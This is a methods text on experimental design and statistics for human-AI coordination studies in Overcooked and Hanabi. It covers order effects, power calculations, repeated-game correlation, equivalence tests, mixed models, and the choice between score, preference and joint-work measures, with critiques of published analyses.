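### What random order cannot remove

If each person plays with the agents in random order, learning the game favours no agent on average. Carryover may still favour one, because people form stronger habits with some agents than with others.

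Suppose a study compares a flexible agent with a stubborn one that keeps colliding with people until they give way. Let $d$ be the flexible agent's true lead when people meet it first, and $p$ the points a person gains from general practice by the time they meet the second agent. Let $c_s$ be the change in the flexible agent's score caused by habits learned with the stubborn agent, and $c_f$ the change in the opposite direction. The flexible agent's measured lead is then

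$$\begin{aligned} \text{stubborn agent first:} &\quad d + p + c_s \\ \text{flexible agent first:} &\quad d - p - c_f \\ \text{average:} &\quad d + \frac{c_s - c_f}{2} \end{aligned}$$

Averaging over the two orders cancels out general practice but leaves half of the difference in carryover. Suppose the agents are equally good at first contact, practice adds 10 points to the second agent's score, and people who learned to give way with the other agent first score 20 points more with the flexible agent. The flexible agent then leads by 30 points when it comes second and trails by 10 when it comes first. Its average lead is 10 points, however many people take part.

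Carryover can also make a flexible agent look worse than it is. If a person who has learned to give way meets an agent that also gives way, both may hesitate. Breaks and a practice game before switching agents may weaken old habits, but a practice game with another agent can teach new ones.

### Balanced orders

Random order can also be uneven by chance. With four agents and 36 people, each agent should come first for nine people, but one could easily come first for six and another for twelve. A Latin square prevents this by putting each agent in each position equally often. A square balanced for carryover also has each agent come directly after every other agent equally often:

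| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The researcher would assign nine of the 36 people to each order. An odd number of agents usually requires twice as many orders as agents, so three agents would require all six possible orders. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) used all six orders to compare an AI assistant, paper instructions and no help.

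Even a balanced square does not remove carryover, because no agent follows itself. Suppose people pick up a habit while playing with agent A that adds 20 points to their score with the next agent. Each of the other three agents follows A in one order out of four, so their averages rise by 5 points while A's stays the same. The square also balances only which agent came immediately before, and a habit may last beyond the next agent.

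### Trial number in the analysis

A statistical model can estimate learning and carryover along with the difference between agents. It needs to count both the total number of games a person has played, $g$, and the number with the current agent, $k$:

$$\text{score} = \text{person} + \text{agent} + f(g) + h_{\text{agent}}(k) + \text{carryover}_{\text{previous agent}} + \text{error}$$

The term $f(g)$ represents learning the game, and $h_{\text{agent}}(k)$ represents changes over repeated games with a particular agent. In the CooT study, a person's first game with the fourth agent would have $g = 25$ and $k = 1$. Comparing that game with first games with earlier agents helps separate the two kinds of learning.

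If everyone plays with A before B, no analysis can separate the difference between the agents from the effect of practice. Assuming that $f(g)$ is linear can also give misleading results, because people usually improve quickly at first and then level off. A small study may not have enough data to estimate every carryover term well.

A non-significant test does not rule out an order effect, though researchers sometimes drop the subject there. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising AI coding agents, compared 16 people's ratings from their first and second sessions and found no significant differences, but notes that learning or carryover could still be present. The measure that changed most rose by 0.29 standard deviations. With 16 people, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of about 0.8 standard deviations.

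Zhu et al. (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 81 people play three negotiation games with different kinds of AI help. The average outcome was 0.556 in the first game, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. Because none of the differences was significant, they concluded that counterbalancing had dealt with order effects. But counterbalancing only spreads people's improvement evenly across the conditions, and a rise of 10 percent by the third game may well be real. Reporting the average for each position, as they did, lets readers judge this.

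### Analysing first encounters alone

The surest way to exclude carryover is to analyze only each person's games with their first agent. The comparison is then between different groups of people, so differences in skill between the groups can affect the result again. This also discards most of the data, and would leave about nine people for each agent in the CooT study.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people played one 200-step game with each of six agents. If the order was random, each agent was the first partner for about 12 people. Each game paired a person with an agent they hadn't played with before, but by the last game they had already played with five others.

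The first-encounter analysis makes sense as a planned check on the full one. If an agent leads by 20 points overall but has no lead among people who met it first, the difference could be due to carryover or, with so few people per agent, to chance.

### First contact and adapted play

Even without order effects, a study has to specify whether it measures how well a person and an agent work together when they first meet or once the person knows the agent. One method can do better at first and another later, as these invented scores show.

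| Agent | Game 1 | Game 8 | Average of all eight games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 60 | 120 | 103 |
| Flexible | 100 | 120 | 114 |

The flexible agent leads by two soups in a person's first game with it but has no lead in the eighth, so the average lead of 11 points doesn't describe either game. The first game is the main test of whether varied training partners prepare an agent for new people, though the eighth may matter more for an agent that someone will use every day.

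Some training methods depend on the partner adapting. *NestRL* (2026) describes a cooking agent trained with simulated partners that tend to wait and see what it does. The agent learned to lead, choosing a recipe before its partner in about 80 percent of games where both could cook everything. When it led, the partner adopted its recipe 84 percent of the time. With a person who also wants to lead, such an agent might do badly in the first game and well once the person has learned to follow.

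Researchers can measure both stages in a diversity study by having people play several games with each agent and reporting each game's score separately. They should choose in advance which game will test the claim. If the agent can also learn, adding a version whose memory is wiped before every game would help show whether the person or the agent adapted. People can still learn the wiped version's habits, so if the normal version outscores it in the eighth game but not in the first, the likely reason is the agent's memory.

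## Working out how many participants are needed

Once a researcher has chosen the games to test the claim, the number of participants determines how small a difference between agents the study can find. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would find with a set probability, called the study's power, which is 80 percent by convention. A study finds a difference when its result is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least that large would come up less than 5 percent of the time if the agents were equally good.

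Researchers often skip this calculation. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) looked at 68 conference papers, drawn from two conferences, that reported experiments on how people respond to robots. Only five included a power analysis. Among the Overcooked studies, *CooT* reports recruiting 36 people and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* reports recruiting 40, but neither gives a calculation behind its number.

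### Two separate groups

Suppose $n$ people play with the old agent and $n$ other people play with the new one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of people's average scores. The gap between the two group averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, which is its typical distance from the true gap.

The result is significant if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50 percent. To reach 80 percent, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

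$$\delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the minimum detectable difference. Writing $d$ for $\delta/\sigma$, the difference in standard deviations, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Halving $d$ quadruples the number of people needed. Each group needs 63 people for a $d$ of 0.5 and about 390 for a $d$ of 0.2.

Bartlett and colleagues give 64 participants per group for a $d$ of 0.5, because an exact calculation accounts for estimating $\sigma$ from the data. With 30 per group, they put the power at about 47.5 percent, so the study would miss a real difference of that size more often than it would detect it.

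To convert this to soups, assume that people's average scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. With 20 people per group, the minimum detectable difference is

$$2.80 \times 40 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 35 \text{ points}$$

The groups in the study by Carroll and colleagues were probably about large enough to detect a difference of nearly two soups per game. Detecting a difference of one soup would take 63 people per group.

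### The same people with both agents

A within-participant design needs fewer people because it removes much of the variation in skill. How much it removes depends on $r$, the correlation between a person's scores with the two agents. The number of people needed is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2(1-r)}{d^2}$$

With a $d$ of 0.5 and an $r$ of 0.5, a study in which each person supplies a score for both agents needs 32 people, compared with a total of 126 for two separate groups. If $r$ were zero, it would need 63 people, still half as many as the two-group study, because each person provides two scores instead of one.

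The table shows what studies of different sizes could find, again assuming a standard deviation of 40 points and a correlation of 0.5. The last column is for studies that compare a new agent with five others and correct for the five comparisons.

| People | Example of a study this size | Detectable difference, one comparison | Detectable difference, five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Sarkar and colleagues | 22 points | 27 points |
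| 36 | *CooT* | 19 points | 23 points |
| 40 | *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* | 18 points | 22 points |
| 73 | *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 13 points | 16 points |

These figures describe the sample sizes, not the actual precision of the four studies, which used different kitchens and game lengths. If each person plays only one short game with each agent, $r$ is probably well below 0.5 because luck strongly affects every score.

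Splitting participants between kitchens also makes small differences harder to detect. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each of the 73 participants played in either Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring. With about 36 people in each kitchen, the smallest detectable difference for five comparisons rises from 16 points to 23. Detecting that an agent's lead is 20 points larger in one kitchen than in the other takes four times as many people as detecting an average lead of 20 points.

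### Choosing the difference to look for

The formula requires a value for the difference before anyone has measured it. Researchers often take it from a pilot study, but small pilots give unreliable estimates. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used an online video study of a robot to plan later experiments. The estimated effects implied a sample of 22 people for one comparison and 6,902 for another.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had the same problem in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. They had planned to calculate their sample size from a pilot, but the pilot effects were so close to zero that detecting them would have required an unrealistic number of people. They instead aimed for a sample large enough to detect a difference that would matter.

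Another common approach is to assume a "medium" effect, a $d$ of 0.5. *MOFU* (2025), a paper on a soft robot, used this value to calculate that it needed 128 people, and acknowledged that its final sample fell short. A conventional effect size is convenient but unrelated to what a player would notice.

In Overcooked, the researcher can reuse the smallest difference of interest chosen when selecting the kitchens, such as one soup per game, and use the pilot only to estimate $\sigma$ and $r$. Those estimates are also rough. In a pilot with ten people, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 80 percent higher than measured, so planning with a larger value is sensible.

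### Counting games as if they were people

Playing five games with each of 20 people produces 100 scores, but these contain less information than scores from one game with each of 100 people, because someone who is slow with the controls will probably be slow in all five games.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's scores are. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. With $m$ games per person, the number of independent scores that the data are worth is

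$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{number of games}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 100 games are equivalent to $100 / 2.2$, or about 45, independent games. Mutzner and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.34 across repeated rounds of a game in which people contributed tokens to a shared fund, so 0.3 is a reasonable starting point, though a cooking game may differ.

Each extra game from the same person adds less information than the one before. With $\rho$ at 0.3, five games from one person are equivalent to about 2.3 independent scores and eight games to about 2.6. However many games that person plays, the equivalent never exceeds about 3.3.

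Ignoring the correlation between games played with the same person makes false positives much more common. Suppose two equally good agents each play 100 games, five with each of 20 people. If we analyze every game as independent, we will find a significant difference about 19 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Carroll and colleagues' analysis appears to have this problem. Their main test gave $F(2,224) = 6.49$. The $F$ statistic compares the variation between agents with the variation left over. The second number in brackets, the error degrees of freedom, depends on how many separate results went into the test. With 60 people, each paired with one of three agents, it could be at most $60 - 3 = 57$ if each person counted as one result. They could have reached 224 only by counting each game as a separate result.

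The analysis adjusted for the kitchen and for "player index", which probably means the starting position. The appendix describes the same adjustments and doesn't mention a term for the participant.

A rough correction is to divide $F$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ and use 57 error degrees of freedom. If $m$ is about four games per person after exclusions and $\rho$ is 0.3, $F$ falls to 3.4 and the $p$ value rises from about 0.002 to 0.04. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the $p$ value is about 0.08. The human-trained agent may well have been better, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the published test suggests.

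The evidence is even weaker when the excluded games are added back. For the full data set, Carroll and colleagues report $F(2,250) = 4.10$ with $p < 0.01$, but that $F$ statistic corresponds to a $p$ value of about 0.018, even before correcting for repeated games.

Strouse and colleagues handled repeated games better by including a term for each participant, which removes differences in general skill. Their comparison of Fictitious Co-Play with self-play gave $t(1707) = 12.3$. With 1,707 degrees of freedom, the model apparently still treated games as independent after allowing for each person's overall level. But a person may play unusually well with one particular agent, which makes their games together alike. Correcting for this would lower the $t$ value, though probably not enough to threaten a result that large. Strouse and colleagues calculated the error bars on their score charts over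 games, which makes those error bars less reliable.

The same mistake can occur in simulation, where thousands of games are easy to run. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) tested agents that share control of a spacecraft with a partner. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and paired each agent with 15 unfamiliar partners from each group. They averaged all the games played by the same agent and partner before calculating confidence intervals. They warn that treating those games as independent would make the intervals "several times too narrow".

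In a human study, averaging each person's games with an agent into one score also gives a paired test the right number of independent results. For the same reason, each three-member team in *Beyond Partner Diversity* should contribute only one score.

### Several comparisons

Each test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. Five independent tests have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one. Tests that all involve the same new agent are not independent, so the chance is somewhat lower, but still well above 5 percent.

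The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, the level falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. The 7.84 in the within-participant formula then rises to 11.7, and the number of people needed for a $d$ of 0.5 rises from 32 to 47.

Sarkar and colleagues compared agents separately in each kitchen. Their four agents form six pairs, so testing every pair in both kitchens would take 12 tests. A Bonferroni correction for just two tests would lower the threshold to 0.025, and CoMeDi's narrow lead over the human expert in the Coordination Ring ($p = 0.045$) would not be significant.

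Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. Simmons and colleagues plan a human study and will consider their hypothesis supported only if their agent significantly beats all three baselines. They won't correct for running three tests, because one lucky result can't support that claim by itself. They would need a correction to claim that their agent beats *at least one* baseline, because a lucky result on any of the tests could support that claim.

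Requiring every test to succeed makes a real effect easier to miss. If each of three independent tests has 80 percent power, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. In the earlier example, raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 47 people instead of 32. The number needed is probably a little lower in practice because the tests share an agent.

Choosing kitchens after seeing the scores is another way of making many comparisons. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published results from 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark. Across all 14 maps together, a method called QMIX did better than one called VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the methods performed equally well, and VDN seemed to learn faster. A researcher who chooses the kitchens and the main comparison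 in advance cannot use the scores to pick a favourable subset, even unintentionally.

### Large effects from small studies

When the true difference is small, a small study can get a statistically significant result only by overestimating it. Suppose the new agent's true lead is 10 points, half the value of a soup, and the study has 20 people per group, whose scores have a standard deviation of 40. The standard error of the difference is 12.6 points, so only a measured gap of 25 points or more will be significant.

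The study has about a 12 percent chance of getting a significant result. When a significant result favours the new agent, the measured lead averages 31 points, three times the true lead. About one significant result in 40 will favour the wrong agent.

This matters when reading published papers, because significant results are more likely to be published. If a study with 20 people per group reports a lead of two soups, the true lead could easily be much smaller. A researcher who uses that figure to plan the next study will recruit too few people. Bartlett and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such studies say that the true effect may be smaller and that a larger study should check it.

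Very large studies have the opposite problem. With 5,000 people per group, a lead of just over two points would usually be statistically significant, although it amounts to about one extra soup every nine games. Reporting the difference in soups with a confidence interval makes both problems easier to see.

### "Not significant" and "equal"

When a difference is not significant, the agents may be equally good, or the study may be too small to detect the difference. Suppose the new agent leads by 5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −15 to 25. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a lead of more than 20 points, the value of one soup.

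In Strouse and colleagues' study, teams with the human-trained agent and teams with the agent from population-based training did not differ significantly in deliveries, but participants significantly preferred the human-trained agent. The lack of a significant difference in deliveries therefore did not show that the two agents were equally good partners.

To show that two agents are about equal, a researcher can use an equivalence test. The steps are:

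1. Choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as one soup in either direction.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −20 points, and separately whether it is below 20.
3. If both tests are significant at the 5 percent level, conclude that any difference is smaller than one soup.

This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −20 and 20. In the example, that interval runs from about −12 to 22, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

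Mutzner and colleagues used this method with 236 people to test whether labelling a programmed player as human or AI changed how many tokens people contributed. Each group had three people and one programmed player. The difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. Because the interval lay within their margin of five tokens either way, they concluded that the label had no effect larger than that.

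The equivalence result calls for caution because Mutzner and colleagues had not preregistered the test, and researchers who set a margin after seeing the data can choose one that fits. The test also treated participants as independent, although the three people in each group saw and responded to the group's total contribution. If the correlation within groups were 0.5, the interval would widen by about 40 percent and extend just past −5.

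Showing that two agents are equivalent also takes a reasonably large study. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the correlation is 0.5 and the agents are truly equal, it takes about 35 people to show that they are within one soup of each other and about 137 to show that they are within half a soup. A study with 15 or 20 participants will rarely justify a claim that a simpler method is "just as good".

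### Mixed models

Averaging each person's games works well when everyone plays the same number of games in the same kitchens. A mixed model can also handle uneven data and several sources of variation at once. It estimates the agents' average difference as a fixed effect and treats other influences as random effects, meaning that the people or training runs in the study are a sample from a larger group. For an Overcooked study, the model could be

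$$\text{score} = \text{agent} + \text{person} + \text{person}{\times}\text{agent} + \text{kitchen} + \text{kitchen}{\times}\text{agent} + \text{run} + \text{error}$$

The person term covers general skill, and the person-by-agent term covers people who play especially well with a particular agent. The run term covers chance differences between training runs, and terms for trial number can account for practice.

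Simmons and colleagues' planned study is a useful template. One hundred people will play 20 games with an agent from each of four methods. Each method will have ten training runs, and each run will play with ten people. Their statistical model averages each person's games with an agent and includes random effects for the person and the training run, plus a term for trial order.

They expect ten runs to be too few to estimate precisely how much runs vary, but they keep the term so that the standard errors allow for that variation. The standard errors may still be slightly too small, because a model sometimes estimates the variation as zero by chance. As a check, a researcher can average the scores for each run and compare the ten averages for one method with the ten for the other.

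Variation between runs also raises the minimum detectable difference. With the 32 people in the earlier example, a study can detect a difference of 20 points if all runs of a method are equally good. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the minimum rises to about 41 points with five runs per method and 32 points with ten. With five runs, recruiting more people cannot bring it below 35 points.

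Treating the kitchen as a random effect makes sense only if the researcher is making a claim about kitchens in general, and five kitchens are a very small sample for that. Suppose the new agent leads by 20 points on average, but its lead varies across kitchens with a standard deviation of 30. Even with unlimited participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average lead across similar kitchens would run from −17 to 57. It is usually better to treat the five kitchens as fixed, report the lead in each, and limit the conclusion to those kitchens.

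No short formula covers all of these terms, but a researcher can estimate power by simulation. The researcher generates data with a known difference and plausible variation, runs the planned analysis, and repeats both steps a thousand times. The estimated power is the share of runs in which the analysis detects the difference.

*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports simulations of this kind, run after an experiment on how people and artificial agents communicate. A sample of 25 people would have clearly supported one of its hypotheses only 41 percent of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the power for a rating of efficiency was 90.3 percent in the difficult condition. A sample that is large enough for one measure can therefore be too small for another. The simulations used effects estimated from the same experiments, so they would overstate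 the power if those estimates were too high. Simulating the smallest difference that would matter, before recruiting anyone, avoids this problem.

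## Choosing between score, preference and measures of joint work

Researchers have to choose the measure that will settle the diversity claim before they calculate a sample size, because the calculation depends on the measure. Overcooked studies use three kinds of measure. The score counts soups. Preference covers which agent people would rather play with and how highly they rate each one. Measures of joint work count events in the recordings, such as how often one player cooks an onion that the other put down.

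Score, preference and measures of joint work can each mislead when used alone. A team can score well because the agent cooked everything while the person stood aside. People can like an agent for reasons unrelated to its training. A count of passed onions shows that the players worked together, but not that doing so earned them any points.

### When people prefer an agent that scores no better

People in Strouse and colleagues' study preferred the human-trained agent to the one from population-based training ($p = 0.003$), although the number of soups delivered did not differ significantly between the two.

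The recordings suggest why people may have liked the Fictitious Co-Play agent best. It spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". Time spent moving is only a rough measure, though, since an agent that wanders aimlessly also moves a lot. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

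Score and preference differ more clearly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players can give only a few hints, and a team can score up to 25 points. The human test in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* measured only score. People averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by Other-Play, which scrambles arbitrary labels, and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

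In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) then compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly ($p = 0.709$), but people clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it better on nearly every question, even though only the Other-Play agent had been designed to work with strangers.

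People's ratings of how well the team played were only weakly related to the score, with correlations of about 0.28. Their ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly related to the score. Most participants considered themselves experienced at Hanabi, so beginners might have judged the agents differently.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, in which 241 people each played with two of eight Hanabi agents. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which discourages private conventions, received some of the highest ratings, so people don't simply dislike trained agents. The correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 after excluding the agent that played at random. At 0.20, the score accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

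The researchers also argue that some features of an agent's play, such as how varied its actions are, predict ratings better than the score does. The evidence for this is thin. Excluding the random agent, the study had only seven agents, so each feature had at most seven values, no matter how many people gave ratings.

A button that let participants mark a partner's move as questionable is more useful for Overcooked. Of the clicks made after the agent played a card, 43 percent were for a card already known to be unplayable. Obvious mistakes like these may put people off even when they lose few points. Overcooked moves too fast for people to press an extra button during play, but they could mark such moments while watching a replay.

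### Preference with the score held constant

*Controllable Complementarity* reports two Overcooked experiments, and preference followed the score in only one of them. Both used an agent trained with changing private bonuses for adding onions, plating soup and delivering it. These bonuses varied the agent's behavior during training, much as a varied partner population would.

In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent, twice in each of the five original kitchens. They played with each agent for 45 seconds and then had to say which they preferred. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and people preferred it in the same four kitchens. When one agent is clearly more productive, score and preference may agree, in which case asking about preference adds little.

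In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same agent. Before each round, they could adjust the first version's bonuses to encourage or discourage adding onions and delivering soup. The second version's settings were visible but fixed, and the third's were hidden. In each of two kitchens, participants played three rounds with each version and then chose a partner for a final round.

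After every round, participants rated the agent on a 21-point scale. A statistical model estimated how much each feature added to the ratings while holding the other features, including the score, constant.

| Compared with hidden settings | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings the person controls | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
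| Each extra dish served | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Letting people control the agent raised the effectiveness rating by about as much as 1.2 extra dishes would have. Seeing the settings made the agent seem more predictable but not significantly more enjoyable. In the final round, people most often chose the version they could control.

They also gave up some points for predictability. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better.

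The experiment shows how easily something other than training can change the ratings, although it did not test a diversity objective. If a new agent comes with a status display or a settings panel, the older agent needs one too. Otherwise people may prefer the new agent because of its interface.

### Counting passed onions

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed a measure of joint work based on what each action requires and what it changes. Picking an onion up from a counter requires an onion to be there, and putting one down makes that true. Two players' actions are interdependent when one supplies what the other needs:

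$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

Here $\text{add}$ lists the facts that player $j$'s action makes true at step $t$, and $\text{pre}$ lists the facts that must be true for player $i$'s action $k$ steps later.

Suppose one chef in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the middle counter, and the other picks it up and cooks it. The researchers count this as a constructive interdependence, or a useful pass. The item has to contribute to the team's goal and can't simply go back and forth, so the exchange doesn't count if the second chef puts the onion down again and the first takes it back.

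The researchers tested whether agents respond to a cooperative partner by scripting a chef that only puts onions on the counter. The agent had to pick up the onions, cook them and serve the soup. The table gives averages over 50 games in Counter Circuit.

| Agent | Score | Useful passes | Offered onions left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 89% |
| MEP | 43 | 0.83 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 100% |
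| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 0 | 100% |

COLE and MEP made about two soups per game, which takes six onions, so they must have fetched most of the onions themselves. The other two agents' failure would have been clear from the score alone. HSP's result is surprising because Yu and colleagues found that HSP passed onions successfully more often than other agents when playing with people. HSP may be better at giving onions than at taking them, or this copy may have come from a different training run.

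Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 university students, of whom five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. An offer here is an item that the person put where the agent could pick it up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful passes | Offers unused | Forced Coordination: score | Useful passes | Offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
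| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and useful passes was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish a soup alone, and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. The researchers conclude that score is a reasonable measure of cooperation in Forced Coordination but not in Counter Circuit.

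The map explains most of the stronger correlation. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other side, so each 20 points requires four passes. COLE's average of 56.87 points would require 11.37 passes, which is the average the researchers report. The other three agents' average passes are also within 0.2 of the number calculated this way. Useful passes and soups measure almost the same thing in this kitchen, so reporting both adds little. The share of unused offers is more informative there because it can show wasted work.

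The weaker correlation is uncertain. If each of the 31 people contributed one result, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.51. The number of useful passes in Counter Circuit was also low for every agent and barely varied, which makes a strong correlation unlikely.

Some of the figures need checking before anyone reuses them:

- The text gives MEP 1.83 useful passes with the scripted partner, while the table gives 0.83.
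- The text calls MEP's 140 points the highest Counter Circuit score with the human proxy, but the table has HSP at 160.
- According to the text, useless exchanges always outnumbered useful passes when agents played with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit. The table shows the opposite for COLE, with 6.58 useless exchanges and 10.23 useful passes.
- MEP has exactly the same numbers of useful passes with a copy of itself as with the human proxy, 1.05 and 29.5 in the two kitchens, which may be a copying error.

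None of these changes the broad pattern, but they make small differences between agents hard to trust.

### Does a low count mean a poor partner?

Each chef in Counter Circuit can cook alone, and working separately may be just as efficient as working together. Low interdependence there may not be a failure to cooperate, although Biswas and colleagues treat it as one. They describe passing as the more efficient plan, but their results don't show an advantage. In self-play, COLE and HSP both scored 120 points, although COLE made 10.23 useful passes per game and HSP made 1.82.

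The researchers also retrained Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP agents with an extra reward for useful passes. The agents learned to pass more, but their scores stayed about the same. If passing had been much more efficient, the scores should have risen. A low count of passes in a kitchen where passing isn't much more efficient may show only that the kitchen did not test cooperation.

This defence is less convincing for the games with people. One person working alone can earn roughly 60 points in Counter Circuit over 400 steps. If these games were about that long, only COLE's teams scored higher than that. The other teams passed little and cooked little, so they had not found an efficient way to work separately.

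Ignored offers are also harder to justify than a low total score, because once a partner has carried an onion to the counter and is waiting, using it will often be the quickest option. In Counter Circuit, COLE left the smallest share of people's offers unused and scored highest, while Fictitious Co-Play left the largest share unused and scored lowest. With only four agents, this is only weak evidence that responding to offers helps.

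The measure counts every onion put on a counter as an offer, but people also put onions down to free their hands. People may also stop offering onions to an agent that ignores them, which leaves fewer failures to count. A paper should therefore report the number of offers as well as the share that the agent used.

A researcher can test whether passing items raises the score in a kitchen by scripting one pair of chefs that pass items and another pair that work separately, then comparing their best scores. In Paleja and colleagues' Optional Collaboration kitchen, the scripted pair that shared scored higher, so an agent that never shares there misses out on about 100 points. If the two pairs score about the same, the number of passes reflects a style of play and should not count for or against an agent.

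The measure also misses cooperation that involves no shared object. Two chefs who walk the same way around the Coordination Ring are coordinating well even if they never pass anything. In that kitchen, collisions, time spent blocked and direction of travel are better measures of joint work.

### Asking people for ratings

A pairwise question asks which of two agents a person prefers. It is easy to answer, and people who rate every agent highly don't distort the result. But it can't show whether both agents were good or both were terrible. A forced choice also hides indifference. Strouse and colleagues avoided this by using a five-point scale for strength of preference.

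On an agreement scale, participants rate how far they agree with a statement such as "the agent was predictable". These ratings can show that both agents were bad, but people use the scale differently, so the comparison should be between the same person's ratings of each agent. A short study can combine a few of these statements after each agent with one overall comparison at the end.

Asking for ratings after every game shows how opinions change, but it takes time and draws players' attention to whatever the questions mention. In the 2021 Hanabi study, people rated 12 statements after each of six games. In the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues asked eight questions after all four games with an agent, and left the first game out of the analysis. Leaving it out suits a claim about adapted play, but a claim about first contact requires ratings right after the first game.

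In *Controllable Complementarity*, each extra dish raised the effectiveness rating by 1.25 steps, so two lucky deliveries could affect a rating more than control over the agent did. Asking for ratings before the final score appears may help a little, though people will usually have a rough idea of how they did. Averaging ratings over several games also reduces the influence of luck.

If people prefer a new agent because it helps them make more soup, adjusting the ratings for score removes part of the benefit that the study set out to measure. The unadjusted rating shows whether people liked the agent more, while the adjusted rating estimates whether they would still like it more if the scores were equal. Both are worth reporting, with the unadjusted one first.

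Testing many questions separately raises the risk of a false positive, just as comparing many agents does. Siu and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons at the end of the 2021 Hanabi study. It compares the smallest $p$ value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first $p$ value that exceeds its threshold.

It is often better to combine related questions into one score before looking at the data, but only if the questions measure roughly the same thing. The 2025 study, for example, added up six answers about teamwork, trust and predictability.

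*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires for measuring cooperation, tested with 409 people across three studies. One measures how cooperative a partner seemed in a single interaction, including whether its intentions were clear. The other measures whether the person felt part of a team, with separate questions about the team, the person's own contribution and the partner's. The first suits a short Overcooked game better, while the second is more useful after repeated play.

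Both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. The studies used Hanabi, chatbots and a trip planner for electric cars, so a pilot in Overcooked is still necessary. In the Hanabi study, Attig and colleagues also asked people how confident they felt answering each question. Doing the same in the pilot would show which questions make no sense for a silent chef.

The Hanabi participants learned whether their partner was human or artificial after playing but before giving their ratings. The ratings may therefore partly reflect their opinions of AI. In a study that compares training methods, it is safer to tell participants nothing about the agents until they have answered every question.

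### Naming the main measure in advance

Basing the claim on whichever of the three measures turns out significant makes a false positive more likely. Choosing one main measure before the study avoids this, and that choice should depend on how the claim is worded.

| Claim | Main measure |
|---|---|
| People and the new agent get more done together | Team score, in soups per game |
| People would rather play with the new agent | One overall pairwise preference |
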